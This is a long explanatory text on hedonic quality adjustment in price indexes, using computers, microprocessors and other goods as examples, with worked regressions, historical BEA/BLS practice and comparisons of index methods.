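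The complaint has some force for people who did not want the improvement. An index that holds quality constant does not measure how much cash a household needs to replace a broken television. If the shop now has only the plasma set, a family that was happy with the old one has to spend $1,000 more. The larger screen may be worth much less to them than its market value, in which case the adjustment is too large for them.

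### The rise in computer prices in 2026

Quality adjustment can raise an index as well as lower it. Suppose a manufacturer removes $60 worth of memory from a laptop but keeps the price at $800. The adjusted old price is $740, so the index rises 8.1%. If a computer's price goes up while its components stay the same, the whole increase counts as inflation.

The Associated Press reported in *Inflation runs hotter than expected* (2026) that the CPI for computers rose nearly 10% in the year to September 2026, after years of decline. It attributed the increase to more expensive chips, and cited heavy investment in artificial intelligence as a reason for higher prices of chips and consumer electronics.

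The official figures fit this account. The BLS *Consumer Price Index News Release* for October 2026 shows the index for computers, peripherals and smart home assistants rising 3.8% in August, 1.4% in September and 0.5% in October. The three-month increase is 5.8%, an annual rate of about 25%. There is no twelve-month figure for October because BLS collected no survey data in October 2025, during a lapse in government funding.

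The rise came late in the twelve months to September. BLS's index fell 4.0% from September to December 2025, then rose 3.1% in January. In March 2026 it was only 0.4% above its September 2025 level, so nearly all of the increase the Associated Press reported came after March. Even then, the index was more than 60% below its December 2007 level.

Monthly figures for such a small category are imprecise. BLS's one-month analysis table for October 2026 gives a standard error of 0.64 percentage points for computers, so the October rise of 0.5% could easily be noise, but the August rise could not. The smartphone index, which BLS adjusts with a regression, rose by 1.4% in October, its largest monthly increase on record, after falling by 1.7% in August. Rises in these categories, like falls, have little effect on the whole CPI because their weights are small. Computers contributed 0.002 percentage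 points to October's overall increase of 0.4%.

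## Estimating what each characteristic is worth

The value BLS puts on a gigabyte of memory comes from a hedonic function, a regression of products' prices on their measured characteristics. Jack Triplett of the Bureau of Economic Analysis explained the idea in the January 1986 issue of the bureau's *Survey of Current Business* by imagining a grocer who sells only preloaded carts, each at a single price. If the carts hold different mixtures, a regression of their prices on the amounts of milk, bread and so on will estimate a price for each item. A computer is a similar bundle of speed, memory, storage and other things that buyers want.

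For a computer with two characteristics, the linear form of the function is

price = a + b₁ × speed + b₂ × memory + error.

Each b is an implicit price in dollars per unit, and the error term covers everything else that affects the price. The double-log form takes logarithms on both sides:

ln price = a + b₁ × ln speed + b₂ × ln memory + error.

Here each b is the approximate percentage change in price for a 1% increase in a characteristic. If b₁ is 0.5, a computer that is 1% faster costs about 0.5% more. The semi-log form relates the log of price to characteristics in their ordinary units, so each extra gigabyte adds a fixed percentage to the price.

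### Fitting a line to two computers

In month 1, the computer shop sells A, with a performance of 1, for $100 and B, with a performance of 4, for $200. Between A and B the log of price rises by ln 2 and the log of performance by ln 4, so the slope is ln 2 ÷ ln 4, or 0.5. The log of 1 is zero, which makes the intercept ln 100:

ln price = ln 100 + 0.5 × ln performance.

In dollars, the price is $100 times the square root of performance. Computer C, with a performance of 16, would therefore have cost $400 in month 1.

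A line can be drawn through any two points, so the perfect fit is no evidence that this line is the right one. The other two forms fit A and B just as well.

| Form | Price according to the fitted line | Month 1 price of C |
|---|---|---|
| Double-log | $100 × √performance | $400 |
| Linear | $66.67 + $33.33 × performance | $600 |
| Semi-log | Doubles with every 3 extra units of performance | $3,200 |

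The estimates for C are so far apart because C is four times as fast as anything the shop sold in month 1. Determining which form is best requires data on more computers, preferably including some about as fast as C. Real samples need many more observations than coefficients. For the desktop regression it published in 2011, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated 19 coefficients from 2,022 observations.

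### What a coefficient measures

Economists ran hedonic regressions for decades before they had a theory of what the coefficients meant. Palmquist (1989), in *Land as a Differentiated Factor of Production*, credits the theory to Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*. Rosen considered a competitive market in which buyers with different needs and sellers with different costs trade bundles of characteristics. Their trades produce a schedule of prices for computers at each level of performance. Each buyer chooses the level at which a little more performance would cost exactly what it is worth to that buyer, and each seller chooses the level at which a little more would raise the price by exactly what it costs to add.

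A hedonic function estimates this schedule, and a coefficient describes its slope. In the double-log form, the price of one more unit of performance is the coefficient times the ratio of price to performance. This is $50 at A and $25 at B, so buyers of different computers pay different amounts for the same small improvement.

The coefficient does not measure any buyer's tastes or any producer's costs. Someone who buys A to type letters has turned down B's extra performance at $100, so it must be worth no more than that to them, while a laboratory that buys B must value it at $100 or more. An efficient producer may be able to add the same performance for much less. The schedule would reflect buyers' tastes only if all buyers were alike, and production costs only if all sellers were alike. A change in the mix of buyers or in production technology can shift the coefficient even if no individual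 buyer's tastes have changed.

Triplett notes that where sellers face little competition, implicit prices can still reflect what characteristics are worth to users, but they no longer reflect cost. Pakes expects coefficients to be unstable because markups change as new products arrive.

### From cars to computers

Andrew Court named the hedonic method in the 1930s and applied it to cars. Zvi Griliches revived it in the 1960s, also for cars. In 1967 Gregory Chow used it to estimate that quality-adjusted mainframe computer prices fell by 21% a year from 1960 to 1965.

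The national accounts did not reflect such falls for almost two decades. Until December 1985, BEA held its price index for computers constant at 100, which drew growing scepticism as computers became cheaper and more capable. The replacement index came largely from IBM, which offered BEA its own research. Rosanne Cole and five colleagues at IBM described this work in the same issue as Triplett's article. They used annual data for 1972 to 1984 on four kinds of equipment.

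| Equipment | Sample | Coefficients (double-log) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 67 models, 4 manufacturers | Speed 0.78, memory 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Disk drives | 30 models, 10 vendors | Speed 0.33, capacity 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Printers | 480 models, 126 vendors | Speed 0.76, resolution 0.31, fonts 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Displays | 772 models, 115 vendors | Colours 0.40, resolution 0.39, screen capacity 0.09, function keys 0.07 | 0.43 |

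R² is the share of the variation in log prices that the regression accounts for. According to the coefficients for processors, doubling the speed raised the price by 72%, doubling the memory raised it by 16%, and doubling both raised it by 100%.

### Which products and which characteristics

All the products in one regression share the same coefficients, so they should belong to the same market. Cole and colleagues priced components separately because most customers no longer bought complete systems, and because a disk drive's characteristics are easier to measure than a whole system's. They accepted that this approach would miss gains in reliability, ease of installation and ease of use, and so would probably understate the improvement in computing.

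Even similar products may need separate regressions. In *Econometric Estimates of Price Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s*, Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport found different coefficients for desktop and mobile computers. BLS also estimates the two separately. In its 2011 paper, BLS valued a gigabyte of memory at $48.66 in a laptop, nearly twice as much as in a desktop, although the desktop figure may be slightly older.

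Triplett's rule is to choose characteristics that buyers want and that take resources to produce. A variable can predict prices well and still fail this test. In one analysis of refrigerators, the number of ice-cube trays was among the best predictors of price because expensive refrigerators came with more of them. The implicit price of a tray was far above what trays cost in the shops. Early studies of cars similarly used weight to predict price, although few people buy a car because it is heavy.

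For computers, the main decision is whether to use technical specifications or measured performance. Specifications such as clock speed are exact and easy to find, but they matter to a buyer only as far as they predict how quickly the machine will finish a job. Most studies before 1986 used the time a processor took to carry out a single instruction, such as an addition. Cole and colleagues instead used millions of instructions per second (MIPS), averaged over a typical mix of jobs.

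They also had to allow for processors that need different numbers of instructions to do the same work. If a reference machine completes the job mix in N₁ instructions and a second machine needs N₂, the second machine's equivalent rating is its own MIPS × N₁ ÷ N₂. Suppose the reference machine is rated at 10 MIPS and needs 100 million instructions. A second machine rated at 12 MIPS that needs 150 million has an equivalent rating of 8, so it is slower despite its higher rating.

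Measured performance is closer to what buyers pay for, but its usefulness depends on whether the test jobs resemble the buyers' own. Benchmark scores for AI models have the same problem. Performance measures also exist only for machines that someone has tested in a comparable way, so Cole and colleagues had to limit their processors to those of IBM and three makers of compatible machines. BLS has kept using a specification, clock speed, but limits it by type of processor. Its 2011 desktop regression valued a gigahertz at $373 specifically for quad-core processors, which avoids comparing the clock speeds of very different designs.

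### Form, weights and re-estimation

Theory gives little guidance on functional form, so researchers usually choose the form that best fits the data. Cole and colleagues used a Box-Cox test, which compares a family of curves that includes the linear and logarithmic forms, and found that the double-log form fitted best for all four products. BLS uses the linear form for personal computers, which may be suitable because manufacturers' websites let buyers add options at fixed prices. Several values in the BLS laptop regression are whole dollar amounts, such as $30 for a webcam and $69 for a larger battery, which suggests that the regression has partly recovered the sellers' price lists.

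An ordinary regression, like the Jevons index, gives every model equal weight. Weighting each model by its sales would bring the estimated schedule closer to the one most buyers faced, but sales data are often missing. BLS's own price sample is generally too small for a regression, so BLS took prices from magazine advertisements and later from manufacturers' websites, which don't show sales. Cole and colleagues had estimates of shipments by model only for processors, and they used shipments to weight their indexes rather than their regressions.

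The last decision is how often to re-estimate the coefficients. Pooling many years provides more data but assumes the coefficients stay constant. For processors, Cole and colleagues tested that assumption over 1972–84 and could not reject it. BLS considers it unsafe for personal computers and uses data from one period at a time. A compromise is to pool two neighbouring periods. *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services* (Strassner and Wasshausen, 2021) reports that BEA did this for photocopiers from 2003, regressing log price on log copying speed and indicators for features such as colour.

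Coefficients in logs may need updating less often than coefficients in dollars. Cole and colleagues used a single speed coefficient for all 13 years, yet their estimated price for one MIPS fell from about $1.9 million in 1972 to $220,000 in 1984. It fell because it depends on the ratio of price to speed, which dropped steeply. A linear regression from 1972 would have kept valuing speed at the 1972 price.

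### How BEA came to use the results

The regressions produced estimates of much steeper price falls than the matched-model method did. From 1972 to 1984, the matched-model index for processors fell by 8.5% a year, while the index that BEA later adopted fell by 17.8%. By 1984, processor prices were at 34% of their 1972 level on the first measure and 9% on the second. For displays, the annual falls were 1.3% and 7.3%.

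Cole and colleagues attributed the gap to old machines that sellers withdrew without cutting their prices to match the new ones. In 1975, one group of processors cost 69% more than machines of the same speed and memory built with the best technology of the day. To allow for this, the researchers added technology variables to the regressions for processors and disk drives.

Aizcorbe and colleagues later found almost no gap between the methods for personal computers and Intel chips, but they had quarterly data and, for the chips, prices that accounted for discounts. The 1986 study used annual list prices. If makers of outdated machines gave larger discounts without changing their list prices, part of the gap would disappear when measured with transaction prices. Cole and colleagues conceded that only transaction prices could settle the matter.

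David Cartwright described BEA's choice of index in the March 1986 issue of the *Survey of Current Business*. BEA preferred an index that uses actual prices for models on sale in both years and takes only the missing prices from the regression. BEA combined IBM's indexes for the four products with one for tape drives, and used earlier studies to extend the result back to 1969. With 1982 as 100, the new deflator fell from 617 in 1969 to 68.5 in 1984. BEA applied it to business investment, government purchases, exports and imports in gross national product, which was then the headline measure of output. The deflator's effect on measured growth was later disputed.

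The equipment in IBM's samples made up about 44% of computing shipments in 1984 and did not include personal computers. To check whether IBM and its three compatible rivals were typical, BEA ran a similar regression on 187 processors from 17 manufacturers. The speed coefficient was 0.76, almost the same as IBM's 0.78, but the memory coefficient was 0.12 rather than 0.22, and R² dropped from 0.97 to 0.79. The check therefore supports IBM's figure for speed better than its figure for memory, although the larger sample had no technology variables and its speed ratings may not have been comparable across manufacturers.

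### Omitted characteristics

Cartwright gave the main weakness of hedonic methods as their reliance on characteristics that someone can measure. Suppose that in the computer shop B also has a better screen than A, which adds 25% to its price. With A's screen, B would have sold for $160. Four times the performance therefore multiplies the price by only 1.6, and the true coefficient on performance is ln 1.6 ÷ ln 4, or 0.34. A regression that omits the screen still gives 0.5. In a regression with one characteristic included and one omitted,

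estimated coefficient = true coefficient + (effect of the omitted characteristic × its slope on the included one).

The slope is the average rise in the omitted characteristic for each one-unit increase in the included one. Here the second term is ln 1.25 ÷ ln 4, or 0.16, which accounts for the whole error.

Whether this error matters depends on the new computer. If C's screen improves on B's by as much as B's did on A's, the estimate of $400 is still correct, because performance and screens have kept improving together. If C has the same screen as B, it would have cost only $320 in month 1, so its actual price of $200 is a fall of 37.5%, not the 50% that the regression implies. A proxy such as a car's weight has the same flaw. It works until manufacturers find a way to make good cars lighter, and nothing in the regression shows when that happens.

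### Characteristics that move together

If performance and screen quality always rise together, a regression cannot separate their effects on price. In real samples they are usually strongly but not perfectly correlated, which makes their separate coefficients imprecise and sensitive to which other variables the regression includes.

The disk drives in the IBM study show both problems. With only year effects added, the coefficients were 0.41 for speed and 0.46 for capacity. When Cole and colleagues replaced the year effects with measures of each drive's technology, the speed coefficient fell to 0.33 and the capacity coefficient rose to 0.73, which they found more plausible for a storage device. The rise makes sense if newer technology brought both larger capacity and lower prices, because omitting technology would then understate the value of capacity. The sample had only 91 observations,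 and in a version with a separate effect for each technology in each year, the speed coefficient was again 0.33 but its standard error was larger than that.

This imprecision matters most when an agency uses one coefficient by itself, as BLS does when a manufacturer adds memory and changes nothing else. An estimate of a computer's whole price is safer, because an overestimate for one characteristic tends to offset an underestimate for another, provided the two remain correlated. Manufacturers' websites reduce the problem because they let a buyer change only the memory, so the data contain computers that differ in just one respect.

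### Brand effects

Computers with identical specifications often sell for different prices under different brand names. BLS accounts for this by including an indicator variable for each company whose prices differ significantly from the rest. In the 2011 desktop regression, one company's computers cost $223 less than otherwise similar machines, and another's cost $805 less. In the laptop regression, one company's computers cost $667 more.

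BLS attributes these differences to name recognition, customer loyalty and marketing, but they could equally reflect quality that the other variables miss. BLS's earlier *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* listed warranty policy among the things a company effect might capture. The 2011 regression estimated the value of warranties separately, at $164 for three years of next-day repairs and $358 for three years of repairs within four hours. Part of what had looked like a brand premium was therefore the value of the warranty.

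Leaving out company effects distorts the other coefficients. If the company with the lowest prices also installs the most memory, the regression will underestimate the value of memory. But including company effects can hide improvements in quality. If a company makes all its computers sturdier, a regression on the new prices will attribute the extra value to the company's name. When one brand replaces another in a price index, the regression cannot determine whether the difference between their company effects is a difference in quality, so the statistician has to decide whether to count it as one.

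### Characteristics from text and pictures

Choosing and recording characteristics by hand takes expert knowledge of each product. Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, used neural networks instead. They worked with Amazon's own data on sales of clothing, for which a conventional list of characteristics would be hard to write.

They started with two existing networks, BERT for text and ResNet-50 for images, neither of which was originally trained to predict prices. BERT had been trained to fill in missing words, and they trained it further on Amazon's product descriptions and prices. The networks turn each garment's description and photographs into a list of about 2,000 numbers. Another network condenses that list into a much shorter one, and a linear function for each period predicts the price from the short list. This last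 step is an ordinary hedonic regression, except that the networks produce the characteristics.

For garments held back from the training data, the predictions accounted for 80% to 90% of the variation in prices. That is a more demanding test than the R² of 0.95 for BLS's desktops, which measures fit to the same computers BLS used to estimate the coefficients. From 2013 to 2017, the resulting hedonic index fell by about 1% a year and a matched-model index by 3.1%. The matched-model index fell faster, the reverse of the IBM result, as one would expect with seasonal markdowns, though part of the gap may come from chain drift.

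The method loses the interpretation that Triplett wanted, because no number in the list corresponds to a sleeve length or a fabric. The numbers' meaning can also change whenever Bajari and colleagues retrain the network, which they must do to add new periods. An agency could use such a model to estimate the whole price of a missing item but could not look up the value of one more gigabyte. The method also may not work as well for computers as it did for clothing. A photograph shows much of what matters about a dress but almost nothing about a processor's speed, so a computer model would have to rely mainly on the text, where the seller already lists the specifications.

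## Turning the estimates into a price index

A hedonic function describes prices in a single period, whereas a price index compares prices in two. Statisticians have several methods for turning hedonic functions into an index. These methods all give the same result if the computer shop halves the prices of its old machines, but different results if it leaves those prices unchanged.

### Time dummies

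The time-dummy method pools two or more periods in one regression and gives each period its own constant. With performance as the only characteristic,

ln price = a + b × ln performance + δₜ + error,

where δₜ is the constant for period t and equals zero in the first period. Since the regression accounts for performance separately, δₜ measures the log change in price since the first period for a machine of unchanged performance. The index is e to the power of δₜ.

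The time-dummy method holds performance fixed, and it also holds the value of performance fixed because the coefficient on performance, b, is the same in every period. Each extra period adds only one number to estimate, so the method can work with small samples. The index is misleading when the value of performance has changed, because the regression fits one compromise slope to periods that had different slopes.

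Logarithms introduce a smaller error. De Haan shows that when prices scatter around the true line with errors that average zero in dollars, the errors in logs average about minus half their variance. If that variance rises from 0.04 to 0.10 between two periods, the estimated index is about 3% too low.

### Characteristics prices and imputation

A statistician with enough data can instead estimate a separate function for each period, h₁ and h₂. The characteristics-price method uses both to price the same bundle of characteristics, z:

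index = h₂(z) ÷ h₁(z).

The bundle is usually that of the average machine in one of the two periods. It stays fixed, but the value placed on each characteristic can change. If the bundle is outside the range of one period's machines, the result depends on the functional form, as did C's month 1 price, which could be $400, $600 or $3,200.

The imputation method uses the functions to fill in missing prices. An entering item's price relative is its actual current price divided by h₁ of its characteristics. An exiting item's relative is h₂ of its characteristics divided by its actual earlier price. The statistician averages these with the relatives of the continuing items, using a Jevons or weighted formula. As in a matched-model index, each relative compares two prices of the same item, but one of the prices may be an estimate.

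Comparing an actual price with an estimated one can distort the index. Suppose a laptop with an unusually good screen costs $250 and then leaves the market. The regressions omit screen quality and value the laptop at $200 before it leaves and $190 afterwards. Dividing $190 by $250 gives a fall of 24%, mostly because the estimate leaves out the screen. Ehrlich and colleagues avoid this with full imputation, which uses estimates for both prices of every item, including those that stay on the market. For the laptop, this gives a fall from $200 to $190, or 5%. If the hedonic functions are linear in logs, an unweighted full-imputation index equals a characteristics-price index for the average machine.

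### Back to the computer shop

In the double-log form, the methods give the following results for the shop. The average machine has the geometric mean performance, which is 2 in month 1 and 4 in month 2.

| Method | Repriced | Sticky |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-model Jevons | 50% fall | No change |
| Time dummy | 50% fall | 8.8% fall |
| Characteristics prices, month 1's average machine | 50% fall | 5.6% fall |
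| Characteristics prices, month 2's average machine | 50% fall | 20.6% fall |
| Imputing C's month 1 price | 50% fall | 20.6% fall |

In the repriced version, each of the three machines in month 2 costs exactly half what month 1's line predicts for it, so the methods give the same result.

In the sticky version, C lies far below that line. Its imputed price from month 1's function is $400, so its price relative is 0.5. The relatives of A and B are both 1. The geometric mean of the three is the cube root of 0.5, or 0.794, so the index falls 20.6%.

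The time-dummy regression fits one slope to all five prices. The slope is 0.5 in month 1 alone but only 0.25 in month 2, because C costs no more than B. The pooled slope is 0.3 and the month effect is −0.092, a fall of 8.8%. At the pooled slope, C's estimated price in month 1 is about $264, compared with $400 at the month 1 slope. Part of C's low price therefore reduces the estimated value of performance in both months, and only the rest counts as a fall in prices.

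The matched-model index leaves out C, the new machine, and so shows no change. The results differ because the old machines' prices no longer reflect what the new one offers, and each method handles that mismatch differently.

Even the index that falls by 20.6% gives two-thirds of its weight to machines whose prices did not change. If every customer bought B in month 1 and C in month 2, a Törnqvist index using the same imputed price would give B and C half the weight each and fall by 29%.

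### Splitting a movement into price and quality

A time-dummy regression has a constant for each month, so least squares makes the errors within each month sum to zero. The average log price in a month is therefore exactly a + b × (average log performance) + δₜ. Subtracting one month's equation from the next gives

change in δ = change in average log price − b × change in average log performance.

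With several characteristics, the last term is a sum over all of them.

In the sticky version, the geometric average price rises from $141 to $159, or 0.116 in logs. Average performance doubles, which is 0.693 in logs and worth 0.3 × 0.693, or 0.208, at the slope of 0.3. Subtracting this from the price increase gives a quality-adjusted price change of −0.092. The measured fall comes entirely from the quality adjustment, so it depends on the performance test and the slope. In the repriced version, the average price falls by 0.347 in logs and the quality adjustment subtracts another 0.347, so half of the measured fall comes from lower prices.

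Splits like this can explain why people see prices rise while an index falls. Haltiwanger, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) used a related split for notebook computers and found that a shift towards better models explains the increase in the average notebook price. Rodriguez (2026) reports that quality grew faster than quality-adjusted prices fell. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies the identity above to AI services.

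### Choosing between time dummies and imputation

Diewert, Heravi and Silver (2008), in *Hedonic Imputation versus Time Dummy Hedonic Indexes*, analyse why the two approaches can give different results even with the same weights. The shop shows the reason in its simplest form. The geometric mean of the two characteristics-price indexes is a fall of 13.4%, or −0.144 in logs. It follows the same identity as the time-dummy index, except that b is the simple average of the two monthly slopes, 0.375, instead of the pooled 0.3. The gap between the two indexes is therefore

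(average slope − pooled slope) × change in average log performance = 0.075 × 0.693 = 0.052.

The gap disappears if the slope is the same in both months, if average performance does not change, or if the two months contribute equally to the pooled slope. In the shop, month 2 contributes more because it has more machines spread over a wider range, which pulls the pooled slope towards 0.25.

A time-dummy index is thus reliable over short spans in which neither the slope nor the mix of products changes much. Imputation handles larger changes but needs a good sample in every period, since an error in either period's hedonic function directly affects the index. Ehrlich and colleagues note that the assumption of constant coefficients often fails statistical tests, even for neighbouring periods. That would favour imputation where samples are large, although Gorajek (2021) contends that economists'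 arguments for replacing time dummies with imputation are flawed.

### Rolling windows and splicing

When a regression pools many months, each new month of data revises the earlier results. GEKS, the formula that limits chain drift, has the same drawback.

The solution is again a rolling window. The statistician runs the regression on the latest 13 months, say, and keeps only the difference between the last two month effects. If those effects are −0.31 and −0.33, prices fell by 0.02 in logs, and an index of 80 falls to 80 × e^−0.02, or 78.4. Adding a movement to the published series like this is called splicing. The next month, the statistician drops the oldest month from the window and adds the new one.

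The coefficients are constant within a window but can change from one window to the next. They lag after a sudden change in pricing because most months in the window still have the old pricing. Shorter windows adapt sooner but contain less data. Splicing also discards information, since each new window re-estimates the price movements of earlier months and the published index does not include those corrections.

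de Haan and Krsinich (2014), in *Scanner Data and the Treatment of Quality Change in Nonrevisable Price Indexes*, combined rolling windows with imputation. They calculated a Törnqvist index with imputed prices between pairs of months and joined the results with the GEKS formula. For eight consumer electronics products in New Zealand, they found that accounting for quality change could make a substantial difference, and Statistics New Zealand adopted their method for consumer electronics in its CPI. Diewert and Shimizu (2026), in *Scanner Data, Product Churn and Quality Adjustment*, tried an expanding window on Japanese laptop sales, which adds new months without dropping old ones.

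### Why coefficients change, and even change sign

People who expect a coefficient to be the value of a feature find it alarming when the coefficient on memory halves in a year or turns negative. Pakes argues in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's* that it should not alarm them. A product's price is its marginal cost plus a markup, so

h(x) = expected marginal cost given x + expected markup given x,

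where x is the product's characteristics. The markup depends on what rivals sell. When a fast new chip arrives, makers of the previous speed leaders have to accept lower markups, and the function changes at that end even if no buyer's tastes and no producer's costs have changed. A desirable feature can go with a lower price if many firms compete to sell machines that have it. Theory rules this out only for products that are identical in every other respect, and real markets seldom offer enough of those.

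Pakes estimated a separate hedonic function for each year from 1995 to 1999, using samples of 154 to 264 personal computers. In his simpler specification, the coefficient on speed was 2.8 in 1995, −3.2 in 1996 and 16.8 in 1998, and the coefficient on speed squared always had the opposite sign. Tests rejected nearly every hypothesis of constant coefficients, most decisively in 1998, when the Pentium II came to dominate the market. Yet the resulting price indexes hardly depended on which variables he included, because the errors in individual coefficients offset each other.

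An unexpected sign therefore doesn't prove an error, but it isn't reassuring either. The index depends on how well the function predicts whole prices, and Pakes's regressions were fairly weak at this. They accounted for only about 30% to 50% of the variation in prices, so they missed many of the differences between machines.

The errors have more effect when an agency uses coefficients one at a time, as Pakes found when he imitated BLS's adjustments for replacements. With his unrestricted coefficients, some results reached plus or minus 1,000%. A linear regression gave more sensible figures, but it estimated a 0.8% rise for 1997–98 with a standard error of 43 percentage points. BLS's own index, which used a much larger sample for the regression, fell by 35.8% that year.

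### A bound on the cost of living

A hedonic index can put an upper bound on the change in the cost of living even though its coefficients do not measure anyone's tastes. Suppose a customer bought a computer with characteristics x in month 1, and her income changes by h₂(x) − h₁(x), the change in the price of those characteristics. In month 2 she can buy the same computer and have as much left for everything else as before. She may also find something she prefers, so she is at least as well off as she was. The cost of living has therefore risen by no more than the index shows, or fallen by at least as much.

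Pakes points out that for a computer still on sale, this requires only that people value extra income, which is the traditional argument for the Laspeyres index. If the computer has left the market, the argument requires either a close substitute in month 2 or characteristics that all buyers want more of, in which case a statistician can use the price of a machine at least as good. The argument could fail for something like a Model T Ford, which some enthusiasts would still buy at the old price, but too few to cover the costs of making it.

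The argument also assumes that the regression includes everything buyers care about and that buyers use what they buy. Benkard and Bajari (2003), in *Hedonic Price Indexes with Unobserved Product Characteristics, and Application to PC's*, estimated that unrecorded characteristics biased a standard hedonic index for PCs upward by about 1.4% a year. Feenstra and Knittel (2004), in *Re-Assessing the U.S. Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices*, identified a reason a conventional hedonic index may instead overstate the price fall. A computer lasts for years while software keeps changing, so a buyer may pay now for speed that only future programs will use.

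An upper bound can also be far above the true value. In the sticky version of the computer shop, A and B cost the same in both months, so the upper bound is zero change. This bound is correct but not very informative, because anyone who bought B can now buy C for the same money. The index omits such gains whenever buyers value a new product at more than it costs.

Applying the same argument in reverse to the machines of month 2 gives a lower bound. C would have cost $400 in month 1, but at that price its buyer might have chosen B, so counting C as a 50% fall overstates her gain. Therefore, if the $400 estimate is right, the shop's prices fell by at most 20.6%. Ehrlich and colleagues recommend the hedonic Törnqvist index partly because it averages two such bounds. In the unweighted example, the geometric mean of no change and a 20.6% fall is a 10.9% fall. Economists have proved the bounds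 only for arithmetic indexes, but they generally apply the same reasoning to geometric ones.

### Personal computers from 1995 to 1999

Pakes compared several indexes on the same annual data, using sales as weights.

| Annual change | 1995–96 | 1996–97 | 1997–98 | 1998–99 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-model Törnqvist | +1.2% | +0.2% | +9.0% | +1.1% | +2.8% |
| Matched-model Laspeyres | −1.3% | −0.2% | −8.0% | −1.1% | −2.7% |
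| Hedonic, month 1-type bound | −9.7% | −10.8% | −29.5% | −15.5% | −16.4% |
| Hedonic, from later year's machines | −10.4% | −16.7% | −33.7% | −11.9% | −18.1% |
| Time dummy | −13.5% | −9.8% | −16.0% | −17.0% | −14.1% |

Only about 15% of each year's models were still on sale a year later. In 1998 the remaining models included early Pentium II machines whose prices and sales both rose, so the matched-model Törnqvist index went up in the year when the hedonic indexes fell the most. The time-dummy index has a similar average to the other hedonic indexes but shows only about half of their 1998 fall, because it applies the same coefficients to all five years.

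Pakes also tried a hybrid index that uses actual prices for surviving machines and hedonic estimates for the rest. It fell by 18.2% a year, close to the full hedonic index, because so few machines survived.

These figures are strong evidence against annual matching but weaker evidence against matching in general. The quarterly matched-model indexes of Aizcorbe, Corrado and Doms fell by about 30% a year for desktops over a similar period. Pakes expected BLS's monthly index to have the same bias as his annual one because the BLS sample lost models at the same annual rate. But that assumes the bias depends only on how many models disappear, whereas monthly data also include price cuts on models before they disappear.

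### Inferring quality from what people buy

Statisticians can also estimate quality without data on product characteristics. If a new product wins a large share of sales at its price, buyers must consider it good value, and a model of demand can use that share to estimate a quality-adjusted price change. The usual model, which also underlies Feenstra's correction for products entering and leaving the market, uses a single parameter, σ, for how readily buyers switch between products.

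The Sato-Vartia index applies this model to continuing items only. Feenstra's index adds that correction. The newest version, Redding and Weinstein's CES unified price index (CUPI), also allows the appeal of continuing products to change:

ln CUPI = Feenstra's correction + ln Jevons index + (average log change in sales shares ÷ (σ − 1)).

The last two terms cover continuing items and give each the same weight, however little it sells.

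In a 2026 article in the *American Economic Review*, Ehrlich and colleagues compared these indexes with hedonic ones. They used quarterly US sales data from 2014 to 2018 for five types of goods, and estimated σ to be between 5.2 and 7.8.

| Average annual change | Memory cards | Coffee makers | Headphones | Boys' jeans | Work shoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-model Törnqvist | −16.9% | −8.9% | −11.6% | −7.6% | −3.3% |
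| Hedonic Törnqvist | −20.1% | −9.6% | −14.1% | −9.2% | −3.8% |
| Sato-Vartia | −16.2% | −8.2% | −11.7% | −6.2% | −3.1% |
| Feenstra | −16.8% | −8.9% | −12.5% | −6.9% | −3.8% |
| CUPI | −20.6% | −11.1% | −24.1% | −34.7% | −6.1% |

Their hedonic index has an extra step to account for unrecorded characteristics. They first regress last quarter's log prices on the recorded characteristics and keep the errors. An item priced above its predicted value probably has some unrecorded advantage. They then regress the change in log price on the characteristics and last quarter's error, which also estimates how quickly such advantages lose value. New items have no earlier error, so the main version sets theirs to zero on average. Two other ways of handling new items gave almost identical results. Leaving memory size out of the regression for memory cards also made little difference.

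The time-dummy method produced a notable quality adjustment only for coffee makers. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that new products often have high prices because of good features missing from the data, and that these high prices wrongly appear as a price rise in a time-dummy regression.

The CUPI's fall of 34.7% a year for jeans is hard to believe. The last few pairs on a clearance rack have low prices and low sales because hardly any are left, but in the model, such low sales can only mean that customers have stopped liking them. The figures in the table already exclude products with the lowest 30% of sales from the equally weighted terms. Without that rule, the index falls by 20% to 40% a year for every group except work shoes, and no single cut-off works for all products.

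Ehrlich and colleagues also studied food sales from 2006 to 2015, using neural networks to predict prices from abbreviated product descriptions. By 2015, the hedonic Törnqvist index showed about 3 percentage points less cumulative inflation than the matched-model version, while Feenstra's correction lowered the Sato-Vartia index by about 4 points. Because the hedonic method relies on product descriptions and Feenstra's on sales shares, their agreement is better evidence of quality improvement in food than either result alone.

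## Checking an index for bias: the case of microprocessors

The PPI for microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, fell by 48% a year between 2000 and 2004 but by only 6% a year between 2009 and 2013. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) asked whether progress in chips had slowed that much or the index had stopped measuring it.

Intel, the dominant producer, kept improving its chips. It shrank their smallest features by 30% about every two years, as it had since the mid-1990s. The performance of new desktop chips on standard tests rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, slower than the 60% of the 1990s but still fast. Yet the average launch price fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. If prices at constant quality had been flat, each new chip would have cost more than the one before because it was better.

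That last figure covers only chips with published test scores, whose launch prices fell faster than those of other chips. But the average launch price of all the Intel desktop chips in the study fell from about $330 in 2005–09 to $190 in 2010–13, so a fall of 6% a year looked too slow even without a regression.

### Posted prices that stopped moving

In the early 2000s, Intel cut the posted prices of its older chips as it launched better ones. Every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 or 2001 had a price cut within four quarters. That share fell to about 60% for chips introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20% for those introduced from 2010 to 2012.

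*Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives an example of what followed. Intel launched the i5-6400 at $182 in 2015. In early 2017 it launched the replacement, the i5-7400, at the same price but with a clock speed of 3.0 gigahertz instead of 2.7. Competitive repricing failed here, as in the sticky-price version of the computer shop example. If neither chip's price ever changes, a matched-model index never records the improvement, and overlap pricing treats the two chips as equal in quality.

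To confirm that posted prices were the cause, Byrne and colleagues built a matched-model index from Intel's price lists alone. It fell by 50%, 23% and 5% a year in three successive periods, almost the same rates as the PPI.

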